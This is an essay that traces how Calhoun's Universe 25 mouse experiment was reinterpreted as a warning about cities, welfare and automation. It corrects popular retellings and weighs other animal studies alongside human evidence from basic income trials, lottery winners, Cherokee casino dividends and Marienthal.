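Calhoun's 1962 article on crowded rats came to be cited more than 150 times a year, often by people who did not study animals. His rodents became a warning about cities and population growth, then about welfare, and now about automation. Ramsden and Adams trace the early part of this history and show that Calhoun helped start it.

### Rodents with human names

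Calhoun described his animals and their housing in terms people already used for human life. He called the nest boxes in Universe 25 "walk-up one-room apartments" and rats that gathered at one water bottle "bar-flies" or "social drinkers". Withdrawn animals were "social dropouts" or "autistics", aggressive females were "Amazons", and violent, hypersexual males were "juvenile delinquents".

Names like these suggest a cause as well as a behavior. Rats at a shared bottle had only learned to drink in company, whereas a human barfly may be there for the alcohol or to avoid going home. Someone who reads about a delinquent rat may assume that its behavior has the same cause as a delinquent teenager's, but a comparison between species has to establish that.

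Calhoun wrote that the "unhealthy connotations" of his term "behavioral sink" were not accidental. English speakers had used "sink" for a gathering place of vice since the sixteenth century.

### The crowded city

The journalist Tom Wolfe brought Calhoun's phrase "behavioral sink" to a much larger readership with his essay "Oh Rotten Gotham! Sliding Down into the Behavioral Sink", which became the last chapter of *The Pump House Gang* (1968). He had walked through New York with the anthropologist Edward Hall, who shared Calhoun's interest in crowding. Wolfe blamed overcrowding for filling people with adrenaline, and wrote that "it got to be easy to look at New Yorkers as animals".

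Calhoun had used "behavioral sink" to mean only a learned habit of eating in company, but Tom Wolfe's essay used it to mean the squalor and bad temper of a whole city. Calhoun did not seem to mind. He wrote in 1977 that Wolfe had used "a considerable literary twist", but that many readers must still have grasped how people can fall into traps without knowing it. Another journalist, Hunter S. Thompson, congratulated Wolfe on the phrase, believing Wolfe had invented it.

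More sober writers also used the rats as evidence about people. The urban critic Lewis Mumford wrote in 1968 that rat experiments had "partly confirmed" that congestion was making big cities violent and the parents in them incompetent. The psychiatrist George Carstairs linked overcrowding in animals to urban riots in a report for a US national commission on violence. In 1971 Senator Robert Packwood drew on Calhoun's work in calling on the government to consider population growth. The zoologist Desmond Morris went furthest. He wrote in 1967 that laboratory experiments had "proved conclusively" that continued population growth would dramatically increase uncontrollable aggression, although no experiment on rodents could prove that about people.

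Calhoun's warning about population differed from the usual one. Wiles, writing in Cabinet (2011), contrasts him with writers such as Paul Ehrlich, whose *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famine and wars over resources. Calhoun's rodents never ran out of food, which suggested that a society could fail long before it starved. Adams and Ramsden, writing for the National Library of Medicine (2017), also connect Universe 25 with "Spaceship Earth", Buckminster Fuller's image of the planet as a closed vessel with finite supplies. Universe 25 was enclosed too, but Calhoun kept replenishing its food.

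Social scientists began to object in the 1970s. Zlutnick and Altman (1972) surveyed newspaper and magazine articles on crowding and concluded that journalists had turned Calhoun's speculative hypotheses into facts. Freedman, whose experiments had found no general harm from density, argued that people who could no longer blame crowding would have to look for other causes, and other critics named poverty and inequality. Ramsden and Adams add that many of Calhoun's critics were attacking the popular version of his work and had not read his technical papers carefully. By then Calhoun was trying to get crowded rodents to cooperate, but few people on either side paid much attention.

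### What Calhoun claimed about people

The leap from mice to humans came from Calhoun himself, not from journalists. He began *Death Squared* by saying that he would mostly speak of mice, "but my thoughts are on man". He presented the paper at a London symposium that, as he recalled the following year, was called "Man in His Place".

The paper's title summarizes his theory. Calhoun read the Book of Revelation as describing two deaths, one of the spirit and one of the body, and he called bodily death "the second death". He had removed nearly all the usual causes of bodily death from the animals' pen, and he called this the death of the second death, or "death squared". Too many animals then survived, their society broke down, and the young that grew up in it suffered the first death, that of the spirit. He concluded that the same result should follow in any social mammal whose usual causes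 of death become much rarer.

Calhoun expected crowding to harm people differently than it harmed mice. Breeding and territorial life were the most complex things the mice did, so the mice lost those. He thought the most complex thing people do is create and use ideas, so the damage in people would appear there. Modern writers usually look instead for a literal match with the mice, in sex and birth rates. Gioia, for example, points out in The Honest Broker that people now have less sex, marry less and have fewer babies.

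The zoologist J. Z. Young, who chaired the London session, rebuked Calhoun for extrapolating carelessly from mice to men. Calhoun added no qualifications. In later work he responded by citing the Ik, who he said had "failed to remain human", and held that the burden of proof lay with people who thought humans were unique. That is a fair reply to anyone who rules out all comparison with animals, but Young could accept that humans are animals and still ask for evidence that the cause Calhoun proposed acts on them.

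In his best-known sentence about people, Calhoun wrote that there was "no logical reason" why a comparable sequence should not lead to human extinction. Logic rules out very little, so this claim is weaker than it sounds and means only that extinction is possible. In the next sentence, he added that violence and disruption follow if there are far fewer roles than people who can fill them and expect to.

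Calhoun also thought people could avoid this outcome. In 1971 he argued against Ehrlich's view that every additional person does harm, and called man a "positive animal" because population growth had spurred invention.

### Doomsday in November 2026

Calhoun nevertheless adopted the most extreme population forecast of his time. Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), extrapolated past growth and calculated that the human population would become infinite in late 2026. The title of his 1960 paper in *Science*, written with two colleagues, gives the date as Friday, November 13. Ramsden and Adams mistakenly give it as Friday, October 13; October 13, 2026 was a Tuesday.

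A population that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. To get there by a fixed date, it has to double faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then all the doublings, however many there are, fit into

$$T + \frac{T}{2} + \frac{T}{4} + \cdots = 2T$$

In 1960, the world had about 3 billion people and nearly 67 years remained. On a curve of this kind, the population would have reached 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018.

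In fact, the world had about 7 billion people in 2010. Growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1 percent. At the peak rate, the population would have doubled in less than 35 years, while at the current rate it would take about 80. On November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Calhoun had good reason to distrust the curve, because growth in Universe 25 had already slowed and stopped when he published the forecast in 1971. He was also casual about dates. In his Newsweek column (1970), Alsop reported Calhoun's estimate that the world would be approaching an "upper threshold" of population around 2008 to 2010. Calhoun first predicted a revolution in electronic communication for 1988, then moved it to 1984 in deference to George Orwell's novel.

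Von Foerster wanted laws limiting families to two children. Calhoun rejected this because he thought a population held steady would stagnate, with each vacated role filled by someone just like the person who left it. He hoped instead for a "Dawnsday", when new technologies and networks of ideas would let a larger population live well.

### From welfare to automation

Early accounts already described the animals' comfort. Alsop wrote that the boxes held everything "the most affluent mouse might want", and Calhoun spoke of an "always replete cafeteria". Ramsden and Adams think Calhoun seemed to question whether a welfare democracy could last by describing a utopia that became hell, where the animals' problems deepened however much he supplied. "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind," he told an interviewer in 1971.

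Calhoun believed that meeting everyone's material needs was not enough and that a society needed some inequality, so people who now cite his mice as an argument against comfort have some support from him. But that was a remark about human society, and he explained what happened to the mice as the result of a shortage of roles.

A talk by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis combined the older worry about welfare with the newer one about machines. According to Stanford University's announcement, *DEL Seminar with Peter Diamandis* (2024), he would ask what people should do under "technological socialism", when all their needs are met and they no longer face challenges. The announcement presents Universe 25 as the chilling result of "too much ease and abundance".

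Diamandis and Steven Kotler made the same argument in *We Are as Gods*, published in April 2026. Kotler's website for the book condenses it to "Abundance without meaning leads to collapse". An interview with Kotler, *A World Without Scarcity*, opens with Universe 25 and moves directly to "human parallels".

The mice are not essential to the book's broader case. Kotler and Diamandis do not mention them in their own summary of it, where they propose large-scale cooperation as the remedy for the harms of abundance. They also describe people today as overloaded with information and decisions until their attention fractures and they burn out. This overload is closer to the constant interruption that Calhoun blamed for fragmenting the mice's behavior than to having too little to do, which is nearly its opposite.

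Gioia draws lessons from the colony about phones, smart refrigerators and virtual reality as well as jobs. He calls the Metaverse, a virtual world that people enter through a headset, the closest human equivalent to Universe 25 ever built. He says the only difference is that people can leave it, at least for now. This difference is large, because confined house mice in an earlier study resumed breeding once some could leave.

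### Two retellings beside the 1973 paper

Gioia quotes *Death Squared* directly. 叫我以实玛利 wrote a detailed Chinese retelling of the passage in *We Are as Gods* and may have introduced some of the errors himself.

| Detail | Calhoun, *Death Squared* | Gioia | 叫我以实玛利, retelling the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | About 55 days | 55 days | 60 days |
| Capacity of the pen | Shelter for 3,840 mice | 3,000 mice | 256 nest sites |
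| When growth slowed | Day 315, at 620 mice | At 620 mice | Steady doubling until day 560 |
| End of breeding | Last surviving birth on day 600, last conception about day 920 | No newborn reached adulthood after day 600 | Last birth on day 920 |
| End of the colony | 122 alive in June 1972; last male expected to die on day 1,780 | All died | 100 alive on day 1,780, when Calhoun removed them |
| Cause | Too many survivors for the available roles | No challenges or purpose | Lost social bonds and abundance without purpose |

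Gioia gets most of the numbers right, but his account of the animals' behavior is much less reliable. He writes that there was no competition in the pen, whereas Calhoun blamed severe competition for the collapse. He also says the dominant males became narcissists who preened, gorged and lost interest in mating. In Calhoun's paper, the dominant males wore themselves out defending their territories, and the sleek males that groomed themselves were younger and had never held a territory.

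Gioia says the trouble began in the northeast corner, where the birth rate dropped enormously. Calhoun reported only that, while the colony was growing fastest, the northeast group had the fewest young of the fourteen groups. He did not describe a drop there, or one that spread. Gioia also says that rape increased and cannibalism became commonplace, but neither claim is in *Death Squared*. Both resemble findings in the 1962 article on rats, in which some males mounted almost any animal and some ate dead pups.

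The autopsy figures Gioia quotes are genuine, but he presents them as findings about Universe 25 when they come from the smaller colony that Calhoun ran alongside it.

Gioia's most revealing change is to leave out the start of a sentence he quotes from Calhoun. He accurately quotes the description of males that "became very inactive" and gathered on the floor, but in the paper the sentence begins "Males who failed withdrew physically and psychologically". The sentence before it explains that the young mice had contested for roles in a full social system. Without this context, Gioia's readers see listless mice in a paradise and don't learn that the mice had fought for a place and lost.

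By contrast, the Chinese retelling gets several dates wrong but keeps more of Calhoun's explanation. The essayist writes that young males struggled to establish territories and find social roles. He places this at day 560, after growth had stopped, whereas Calhoun placed it in the eight months before. The essayist also extends the rapid growth to day 560, which leaves out the phase of slower growth in which the society broke down.

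Retellings give the paper's date for the last conception as the date of the last birth. They also treat the projected date of the last male's death as the day Calhoun ended the study and took out 100 living mice for examination. A count from around November 1972 had already found only 27 mice, all too old to breed.

The essayist also attributes to Calhoun two statements that do not appear in *Death Squared*. One, dated to day 660, describes mice crowding together and hardly breeding although there was plenty of room lower down. In the other, Calhoun says he was most shocked by a "profound apathy", with mice stepping over their dead companions. Calhoun may have made these statements elsewhere, but the essayist gives no source.

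Danaylov reports that Diamandis and Kotler's book quotes Calhoun's line that there is no logical reason why a comparable sequence could not happen to humans. The quotation is accurate, but Danaylov omits the condition about roles that follows it in Calhoun's paper and names the absence of "challenge and meaning" as the cause.

Shorter popular accounts also vary. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Scientists Sealed Eight Mice Inside A Rodent Utopia In The '60s* that all the mice were dead by 1972, but Calhoun still counted 122 that year. The science history magazine Distillations reports that the colony died out by spring 1973, which fits Calhoun's projection, but it uses "behavioral sink" to mean maladjusted behavior spreading from mouse to mouse like a contagion.

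### From too many mice to too much comfort

Most of these errors, such as giving a doubling time of 60 days instead of 55 or the wrong year of extinction, make little difference to what anyone concludes about people or AI. Changing the cause of the colony's collapse matters far more, because the cause determines which human society the colony resembles and what anyone should do about it.

Calhoun thought the danger was too many mice competing for too few social roles in a pen they couldn't leave. He could have responded by letting mice leave, adding space or creating more roles, while still feeding them. If comfort were the cause, none of those changes would have helped, and the remedy would have been to make the mice's lives harder.

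Danaylov writes that the mice had unlimited "food, water, and space", but Calhoun did limit space, though not food or water. A reader who believes space was unlimited can't blame crowding for what happened to the mice, so comfort seems the obvious remaining explanation.

The founding mice came from a laboratory colony that bred well, even though its mice had no more need to struggle than those in Universe 25. This is evidence against blaming comfort alone for the collapse. Universe 25 differed in that nobody thinned out the population and the mice could not leave.

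Because the colony first grew very fast and then stopped breeding, people with opposite fears can both find support in it. Alsop used it in 1970 to warn readers about population growth, while Gioia used it in 2024 to warn that people were having too few babies. In August 2026 Oliverio still named "overpopulation psychosis" as the suspected culprit.

Diamandis and Kotler themselves give a good standard for judging such comparisons. Early in the book, they describe how the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner found that people understand unfamiliar things by matching relations rather than appearances. For example, people can understand an atom by comparing it to a solar system because electrons circle a nucleus roughly as planets circle a sun, even though the two don't look alike.

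Calhoun thought the number of adults competing for each social role mattered more than the plentiful food, which is the surface similarity between a mouse pen and an automated economy. In the pen, that number rose because more mice grew up while the number of roles stayed the same. Automation could also raise it by removing roles, even if the population didn't grow. An argument on this basis would be about lost roles rather than easy lives, and anyone making it would still have to show that people could not create new roles as fast as machines removed the old ones.

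## Animal experiments that suggest other lessons

Universe 25 is one of many experiments in which researchers gave animals free food, company or pleasure. A writer could draw a very different conclusion about people from another of these experiments, even another of Calhoun's.

### Calhoun's cooperating rats

After Universe 25, Calhoun looked for ways to make crowding bearable, beginning with better housing. By September 1978, ADAMHA News reported, nearly 800 mice lived in a round habitat, more than 18 feet across, that was best suited to 100 to 200. Its compartments helped the mice keep to small groups. Calhoun's team also removed each generation's first two or three litters so that later litters would be raised by experienced parents. Many younger mice still showed signs of stress and struggled to find territories. Calhoun expected the colony to fail at between 800 and 1,600 mice, and said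 he was convinced that no fixed environment could fully make up for density.

That month he began an experiment that added social rules. He put 16 rats, about the right number for the space, into each of two identical pens. A coil under each rat's skin let a computer track its movements. In one pen the fountain gave water only when a male and a female were there together, an arrangement Calhoun called "marriage". The researchers also divided the rats into a more active and a less active "social class", and a "dining room" supplied food only when all the rats in it belonged to the same class. The other pen had no such rules. Calhoun hoped the rules would keep the rats well at four times the starting density, and predicted that those in the other pen would withdraw from one another.

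In *What rats can teach us about the dangers of overcrowding*, Ings (2024) reports that as the rats (which he mistakenly calls mice) in Universe 34, Calhoun's last large experiment of this kind, learned to collaborate for food and water, their birth rate stabilised and they became healthier and lived longer. He asks whether culture evolved to protect people from vice.

The 1978 design was better than Universe 25's because it included a control pen. But with only one pen of each kind, a difference between them could still be due to chance. The rules also made the rats cooperate, limited which rats met, and gave them something to do before they could drink, all at the same time. If the rats did better, someone who thinks comfort is harmful could credit the extra effort, while Calhoun could credit the reduction in unwanted contact. A third pen, in which each rat had to do an equally demanding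 task alone, would have helped separate these explanations.

Calhoun's team also made the rules themselves and withheld water from rats that didn't follow them, which is quite different from a culture evolving among the rats. At most, the experiment suggests that rats cope better with crowding when someone organises their contacts.

In an early outdoor pen, Calhoun saw a disorganised group of low-ranking male rats pack the dirt from a new burrow into a ball and roll it out, instead of carrying it out bit by bit. He compared this to the invention of the wheel. According to Distillations' *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022), he concluded that social strife can sometimes make animals smarter. This is a more cheerful lesson about hardship than most people take from his work, but it is based on a single group of rats.

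No other laboratory seems to have repeated the cooperation experiments. According to Ramsden and Adams, the decision to end Calhoun's contract came in 1983, a year before he would have completed his research cycle. The National Library of Medicine holds his 1983 annual report on "cooperation induced modification of behavior in rats", where a historian could look for the measurements behind the favorable results.

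### Rat Park

In the late 1970s the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked whether bad housing was making laboratory rats take drugs. Morphine researchers often kept each rat alone in a small metal cage. Alexander's team built Rat Park, an enclosure with 200 times the floor area of a standard cage. It housed 16 to 20 rats of both sexes, with food, balls, wheels and room to mate. The rats could drink plain water or a morphine solution, which the team sweetened because morphine is bitter.

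In an experiment published in 1981, the team compared four groups of eight rats. One group lived in cages throughout and another in the park. At 65 days of age, a third group moved from cages to the park and a fourth moved from the park to cages. In one condition, caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as males in the park. Rats that had moved from cages to the park refused the stronger morphine solutions, but drank almost as much as caged rats when the solution was weaker and sweeter. In another experiment, the team gave caged rats only morphine solution to drink for 57 days. When these rats moved to the park and had a choice, they drank plain water.

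The journalist Johann Hari made Rat Park famous with a 2015 TED talk, in which he argued that addiction comes mainly from a lack of healthy relationships. The YouTube channel Kurzgesagt turned his argument into a video that more than 19 million people watched. The channel later withdrew the video, saying it had presented a disputed view as the truth.

Alexander's graduate student, Bruce Petrie, failed to repeat the result in 1996. Both his caged rats and his colony rats liked morphine less than the original animals had, and he suggested that his rats differed genetically from Alexander's. If rats of one strain hardly touch morphine even in a bare cage, better housing can't reduce their drinking by much. Alexander may therefore have been right about his own rats, but the effect may not extend even to other rats. The original studies also used few animals, lost some data, and measured drinking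 differently in the cages and the park.

Later experiments support a much narrower claim than Hari's about the main cause of human addiction. Solinas and colleagues found that stimulating surroundings could remove signs of cocaine addiction in mice. Company can evidently compete with drugs, at least in rats. In 2018 Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, even after long experience with heroin or methamphetamine, but they went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the company or punished them for choosing it.

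Alexander built Rat Park to study drugs, but it is also relevant to the effects of comfort. Its rats had free food and no work, and they used less morphine than rats in bare cages. This counts against the view that ease alone harms rodents. But the park never held more than about 20 rats, and Universe 25 was also orderly while its population was small.

### Working for food that is free

In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen trained about 200 rats to press a bar for food pellets and then put a dish of the same pellets in the cage. Many rats kept pressing for part of their food, and those with more practice at the bar earned a larger share. Psychologists use the term *contrafreeloading* for working for food when identical food is freely available. Neuringer (1969) observed it in pigeons and rats, including some that weren't hungry, and Singh (1970) reported a similar preference for earning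 rewards in children.

The behavioral economist Dan Ariely discusses Jensen's rats in a chapter on the meaning of work in *The Upside of Irrationality* (2010). He argues that their behavior contradicts the simple economic view that animals, including people, always seek the most reward for the least effort.

Not every species behaves this way. Delgado, Han and Bain gave 17 pet cats a food puzzle and a tray of free food in ten half-hour trials. The cats ate more from the tray, and eight showed no tendency to work for food. An experiment with six laboratory cats in 1971 had found the same preference for free food. Rothkoff and colleagues (2024) found that pet dogs were willing to work for food but didn't prefer to.

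Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus concluded in a 1997 review that animals are less likely to contrafreeload (work for food when free food is available) when they are hungry and when the work is harder. They explained the behavior as a way of gathering information. A rat that presses the bar now and then learns whether it still delivers food, which would be useful if the free food ran out. Osborne (1977) had proposed that the animals enjoy the sights and sounds that follow a press. Neither explanation requires a rat to value earning its food.

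Of the findings in these experiments, contrafreeloading comes closest to supporting Gioia's belief that mice need challenges. It shows that many well-fed animals will choose some light activity over none. But every animal had free food and could stop working at any time, so the experiments don't show that an animal suffers if it has nothing to work for. To test that, a researcher could leave the dish of free food in every cage, remove the bar that rats press for food from half of them, and compare the rats' health a year later.

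The results could reassure someone worried about post-scarcity, since free food didn't make the rats idle. They resemble a retired gardener who grows tomatoes despite living next to a supermarket, though he would probably feel differently about the garden if he had to live on what he grew.

### The lever and the electrode

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported an experiment in which they implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats. When a rat pressed a lever, it received a current for up to half a second. One rat pressed 742 times an hour on average, and another 1,920 times, or about once every two seconds. Both almost stopped pressing when the researchers turned off the current. When the electrodes were in some other parts of the brain, the current had little effect, and in others the rats avoided it.

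Writers have drawn nearly opposite lessons from this kind of experiment. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes rats that pressed until they collapsed from hunger and exhaustion, and suggests that people too may prefer the excitement of a race to resting after they win. The novelist Larry Niven instead imagined "wireheads", contented people with wires in their brains who have stopped striving for anything. In one of his stories, a man starves to death while connected to the current.

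The starvation was real, but it depended on how the experimenters arranged the choice. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, neglected the food and would have starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had got some of their best results, kept eating. Valenstein and Beer (1964) offered food and stimulation around the clock for days, and their rats still ate and slept enough to stay in good condition.

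The rats may not have been enjoying themselves either. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) stimulated the hypothalamus in a way that made rats eat more, and watched their faces as they tasted sugar. These rats showed no more signs of pleasure than usual. Berridge and others have since distinguished "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and a rat at a lever may want the next pulse intensely without liking it much.

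The basic result is the best established of the four discussed here. Researchers have repeated it in many species, and there are human cases. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman who had an electrode implanted for pain and used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. But not every animal becomes compulsive. When Pascoli and colleagues (2018) let mice stimulate their own dopamine cells with light, only some kept going once each reward came with an electric shock.

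These experiments support a worry about products that act on motivation more directly than ordinary pleasures do. A rat stops eating once it is full, but the current doesn't satiate it. Free groceries and housing are more like the food than the current, so the lever is a poor model of material abundance. It would be a better model of a drug, or of entertainment so compelling that people missed meals for it.

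### Choosing the experiment after the conclusion

Writers can easily find an animal experiment that fits their conclusion about people, whether or not the conclusion is true. They can cite Jensen's rats to argue that people need work, or the cats to argue that they don't. They can also cite Rat Park to argue that comfort and company are good for us, or Universe 25 to argue that comfort is fatal.

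Suppose there are $n$ well-known animal experiments, and each has a probability $q$ of seeming to support some conclusion about people even if that conclusion is false. If the experiments are independent, the chance that at least one of them seems to support it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a conclusion is false but each of ten experiments independently has a one in four chance of seeming to support it, a writer has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Even if the writer were certain to find one when the conclusion was true, that would be only about 1.06 times as likely as finding one when it was false. These numbers are invented, but having more experiments to search would bring the ratio even closer to 1.

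Loose interpretation makes the search even easier because it raises $q$. Distillations compares Calhoun's work to a Rorschach blot, in which people see what they want to see. Some writers have used his mouse experiments to condemn women who choose not to have children.

The chosen experiment is still as good as it was before as evidence about its own animals. The mistake is to count it and leave out the nine others. If the writer had named the experiment before knowing its result, and promised to accept the result either way, it could have counted against the conclusion as well as for it.

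Readers can be misled even if they weren't looking for a particular result, because popular writers largely left out Calhoun's search for a remedy, as Ramsden and Adams describe. Someone who comes across his work by chance is much more likely to hear about the mice that died out than about the rats that learned to share a fountain. A writer who was already sure that abundance is dangerous, and then searched for a colony that collapsed, has no more reason to believe it after finding one.

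## Human evidence on income without work and on lost work

No one has lived in a post-scarcity society, but many people have received money they didn't have to work for, and many others have lost jobs they could not replace. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who gets money, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Natural experiments study people who got money from a source the researchers didn't control, such as a lottery or a new casino. The evidence also includes a famous case study of an Austrian village that lost its only large employer.

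### A thousand dollars a month in Illinois and Texas

One of the largest of these trials grew out of Sam Altman's belief that some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaces people in jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had often expressed this view.

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household incomes had averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payments added about 40 percent to that income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues tracked the participants' work through surveys, state records and diaries on a phone app for *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024).

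Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30 hours. They were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, 63 percent of whom were employed. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reported a difference of 2 points. The 4.1-point estimate, from the January 2026 revision, combines surveys, which alone show a difference of 2.3 points, with state employment records, which show 6.6.

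Apart from the payments, recipients' own income fell by about $1,800 a year. They were getting $950 a month more than the control group, so they gave up about 16 cents of other income for each extra dollar:

$$\frac{1{,}800}{12 \times 950} \approx 0.16$$

Their partners also cut back, so the figure for the whole household is about 28 cents. At 16 cents per dollar, a payment of about $200,000 a year would reduce the average participant's other income to zero. A linear extrapolation that far is unreliable, especially since participants with higher incomes cut back more. But $12,000 a year is clearly far too little to make work unnecessary.

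Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise, job searching or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. They spent about as much time with friends, with their children and alone as the control group did. They therefore neither withdrew from other people, as Calhoun's "beautiful ones" did from other mice, nor took up the creative and spiritual pursuits that Bostrom hopes for, though an extra hour or two a week is not much time for either.

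The money made recipients feel better for about a year. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded. Recipients used more hospital, emergency and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, nor did their mental health after the first year. Supporters of basic income had hoped that a steady payment would remove a major source of chronic stress, and the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* calls the results sobering.

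The benefits may have faded because people got used to the money. They could also have faded because the first year fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually helpful, or because inflation reduced what $1,000 could buy by about 15 percent over the three years.

Recipients also knew that the payments would stop. Someone who expects $1,000 a month for three years may be less willing to leave a bad job for good than someone who expects it for life. Recipients did more to look for work in the final year. After the payments ended, the employment gap between them and the control group was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A permanent income might therefore reduce work more than this one did, and it might also give people enough time to build their lives around something else.

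Baby's First Years, another American trial, made smaller payments over a longer period, giving 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month. After four years, Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) found no improvement in the mothers' mental health or in their reports of their children's health (*Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*). They suggest that an 18 percent rise in income may have been too small, or that benefits may appear only later in life. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* found that the mothers who got more money did report doing more enriching activities with their children during the first three years.

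### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years, enough to cover the most basic needs. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares these villages with 100 that received nothing, 80 that received the same payments for only two years, and 71 where each adult got about $500 at once. Payments began in 2018, and the results come from surveys nearly two years later.

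People in the 12-year villages did not work less overall, but they spent fewer hours on paid farm labor and more in their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses grew by a quarter, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Wages rose, and people ate better and reported less depression.

These villages are not unusual. A statistical summary of 115 studies of cash programs in low- and middle-income countries found that recipients worked more on average (quoted in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). Cash can make more work possible, for example when a tailor uses it to buy a sewing machine she couldn't otherwise afford.

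This is good evidence that a guaranteed income does not make people idle when they have useful things to do but lack the money to start them. It is much weaker evidence about people who have plenty of money and nothing useful to do, the situation that worries Gioia.

People who received the 12-year payments became happier but felt less in control of their lives, which Banerjee and colleagues call puzzling. If the effect lasts, it will support Teslo's view that prosperity doesn't settle people's fears about agency. But it was smaller and not statistically significant in the villages with two-year or one-time payments, and it may be due to chance, since the researchers measured many outcomes.

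When the pandemic reached Kenya, recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses. The research summary in *How does a basic income affect recipients during COVID-19?* reports that they still suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than people without payments. A guaranteed income can therefore protect people when they lose income from work, at least for a few months. The payments are promised until about 2030, so surveys from the first two years can't show how people behave after a decade of payments, or as the payments near their end.

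### Swedish lottery winners

A lottery winner keeps the prize for good, and it can be much larger than a trial payment. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower, but only modestly. For every 100 kronor won, a 20-year-old earns an estimated 17 kronor less over the rest of his life, and a 60-year-old an estimated 4 kronor less. The older winner has fewer working years left in which to cut back.

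Vivalt and colleagues cite other research on lottery winners that found lasting gains in well-being. This is some evidence that people do not always get used to money, so it is harder to generalise from the fading benefits in Illinois and Texas.

But a lottery winner lives among people who still work. If she quits, her friends are at work during the day, and if she gets bored, she can probably find another job. She also has no reason to think her work is no longer needed. Her choices are evidence of what people do when they are free to stop working, but people whom machines have replaced might behave quite differently.

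### Casino dividends in North Carolina

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in western North Carolina in 1996 and has since paid every member of the tribe a share of the profits, whether or not they work. The payments averaged at least $5,000 a year. Children's shares stayed in a trust fund until the children finished high school. The payments had no effect on whether parents were in the labor force, according to the review *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*.

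Researchers had been following children in the area since 1993, when they were 9, 11 or 13. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) compared 320 Cherokee participants with 946 others at ages 25 and 30. After adjustment for differences that existed before the casino opened, the Cherokee participants had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety and half as many of depression. They also had better physical health and finances, but not better social relationships.

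Ancestry rather than chance determined who got the money, so some other difference between the two groups could explain their different outcomes. The tribe also put half of the casino proceeds into the community. Copeland and colleagues respond that people whose families had received payments for longer were better off, which most other explanations would not predict. They report 22 percent less anxiety for each year of payments during childhood.

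This trend is less informative than it looks, because the calculation counts every non-Cherokee participant as having had zero years of payments, while the Cherokee participants averaged about four. Even if all the Cherokee participants had benefited equally, whether their families were paid for two years or six, a trend fitted to everyone would still show a reduction of about 20 percent a year.

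Comparisons among the Cherokee alone are more convincing. According to *Annual Research Review*, in young adulthood the dividends had the strongest effects on psychiatric disorders in the youngest group, whose families had received them the longest. Some of these children are now parents, and *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* reports that third-graders scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in math and reading if their mothers had spent ten more years of childhood under the dividends.

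Accidental deaths rose in months when the tribe made large payments, according to the same article. Alaska has paid all its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenues since 1982, and one analysis found 13 percent more deaths in the weeks after payment. A later study with more years of data, *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality*, found no increase in deaths or serious injuries. If large payments do cause accidents, smaller and more frequent ones might avoid the problem.

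The Cherokee dividends come closer than any trial to a permanent income for a whole community. But $5,000 a year is not enough to live on, and the casino brought jobs as well as dividends.

### Marienthal after the factory closed

Marienthal was a village near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. The factory closed in stages in 1929 and 1930, and by the winter of 1931–32 about three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. That winter Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues recorded what the villagers ate, earned, read and did all day, and they published the results in 1933 as *Marienthal*.

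The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Men stood around in the street, walked more slowly than the women, and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. When schoolchildren wrote down what they wanted for Christmas, the presents they listed would have cost about a third as much as those listed by children in nearby villages.

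The researchers described most families as resigned. These families still kept their homes in order and looked after their children, but had stopped making plans. About a quarter of families were "unbroken", and a smaller number were in despair or apathetic.

Marienthal is the human case here that most resembles the withdrawal Calhoun saw in his mice, but its people were also very poor. Relief paid much less than the factory had, it ran out over time, and people could lose it for earning a little on the side. Families with more money tended to be in better spirits. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while apathetic families had about 19.

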